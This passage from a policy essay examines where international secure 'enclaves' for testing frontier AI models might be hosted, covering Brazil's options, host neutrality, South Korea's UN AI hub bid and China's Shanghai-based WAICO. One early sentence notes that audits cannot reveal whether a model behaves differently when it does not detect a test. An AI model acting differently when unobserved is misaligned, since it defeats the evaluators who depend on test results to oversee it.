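But until those countries act together, nothing obliges the developer to send a model, and Brazil might learn more, sooner, by other means. Singapore has no frontier developer either, and its institute tested Gemini on harmful content specific to Singapore without a treaty or a building. Brazil could do the same in Portuguese. It could also read audits that other governments require. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor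 every year. These audits check compliance with Illinois law, so they may leave out much of what worries Brazil.

I would start with those cheaper options. They can't show whether a model behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test, so there is still a case for an enclave. But they would train people who could use one, and a country needs people qualified to read the charts for its seat on the council to be of much value.

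### Does the host have to be neutral?

A neutral host appeals to rivals because neither would have to keep its secrets where the other controls the police. It also appeals to smaller states that don't want to choose between two blocs. Switzerland is the obvious candidate, and Singapore has appeared in proposals for the same reason.

Experience suggests that a host country's neutrality matters less than it might seem. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, yet Russia and China are members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In 2018, Dutch officers caught a Russian hacking team outside its headquarters with help from British intelligence, which a country outside Western alliances might not have received. A host also needs chips and models, and it needs American consent to get American ones, whatever its foreign policy.

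A host country can be judged by whether it has a reason to steal the model, whether it can catch someone else who tries, and what it would lose by breaking its promises. A small country that already hosts several international organizations has more to lose, because the other organizations would notice. A country with its own ambitious AI companies has more reason to steal the model.

Hosts usually contribute to the site, often by providing a building, as Kazakhstan does for the nuclear agency's uranium. In return they get skilled residents, work for local universities and a reputation for being useful. An enclave's host might also hear about dangerous models early, though it could not demand the findings. The developer should ask what the host expects, since a government that hopes to learn how to build models is a poor choice to guard the enclave.

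### South Korea's bid

South Korea is the most active bidder for UN work on AI. In March 2026 it signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies, including the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) notes that the letter creates no institution and does not settle immunities or funding. It also argues that South Korea, as an American ally, can't present itself as neutral and should instead promise to keep the platform from serving any single power. South Korea has hosted a major international body, the Green Climate Fund, under a formal headquarters agreement.

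The project has since grown. The Korea Times' *PM vows to make seamless preparations to launch Global AI Hub* (2026) reported in September that it was expected to involve nine global organizations and five development banks. The government had still not chosen a site. The prime minister's office hopes to share AI infrastructure with UN bodies, run joint projects and make Korea a base for international cooperation, according to OhmyNews' *김민석 총리 "'UN AI 허브' 유치에 적극 나서겠다*. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, said Korea could become "the UN's AI headquarters in the long term", as The Korea Herald's *Finance Minister eyes Korea as UN AI hub* reported in April.

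The hub would apply AI to problems such as disease control and climate change, which doesn't require secure rooms or the study of companies' closed models. It could still make an enclave easier to set up later, because a UN agency in Korea would bring its immunities and the government would have staff used to working with one. Korea will also help lead preparations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, where it could propose an enclave.

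An American developer would worry that South Korea might use what it learned from the developer's models to compete with it. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reports that the country wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Koo has said that Korea can hardly compete with the United States in large language models and should concentrate on small ones. That is only a little reassuring, because techniques learned from a large model can help someone build a good small one.

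### The organization in Shanghai

China's proposal has gone further. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

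Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, gives the fullest account of the organization's rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote on the organization's council. Members aim for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. The organization may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Its agreement doesn't create a standing body of independent scientists, require arbitration, or limit how much of the budget one donor may supply.

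An enclave would need several things that are missing, including arbitration and independent scientists. Without arbitration, a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on consultations. Without independent scientists, nobody outside the secretariat and the council could defend an unwelcome finding. A member might also cite the limit to civilian uses to object to research on whether a model could help design weapons.

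American developers are very unlikely to take part. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined WAICO, and Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries belonging to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has joined both, so it may be the first case to show whether the United States will enforce the warning.

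A WAICO enclave would more plausibly host Chinese closed models and researchers from developing countries. It could let Indonesia, for example, look inside systems that its own companies use, an opportunity no American developer has offered it. But China would be both the developer's home state and the enclave's host state, so Indonesian scientists would depend on one government for their visas, access to the model and policing, much as Korean scientists would at an enclave in San Francisco.
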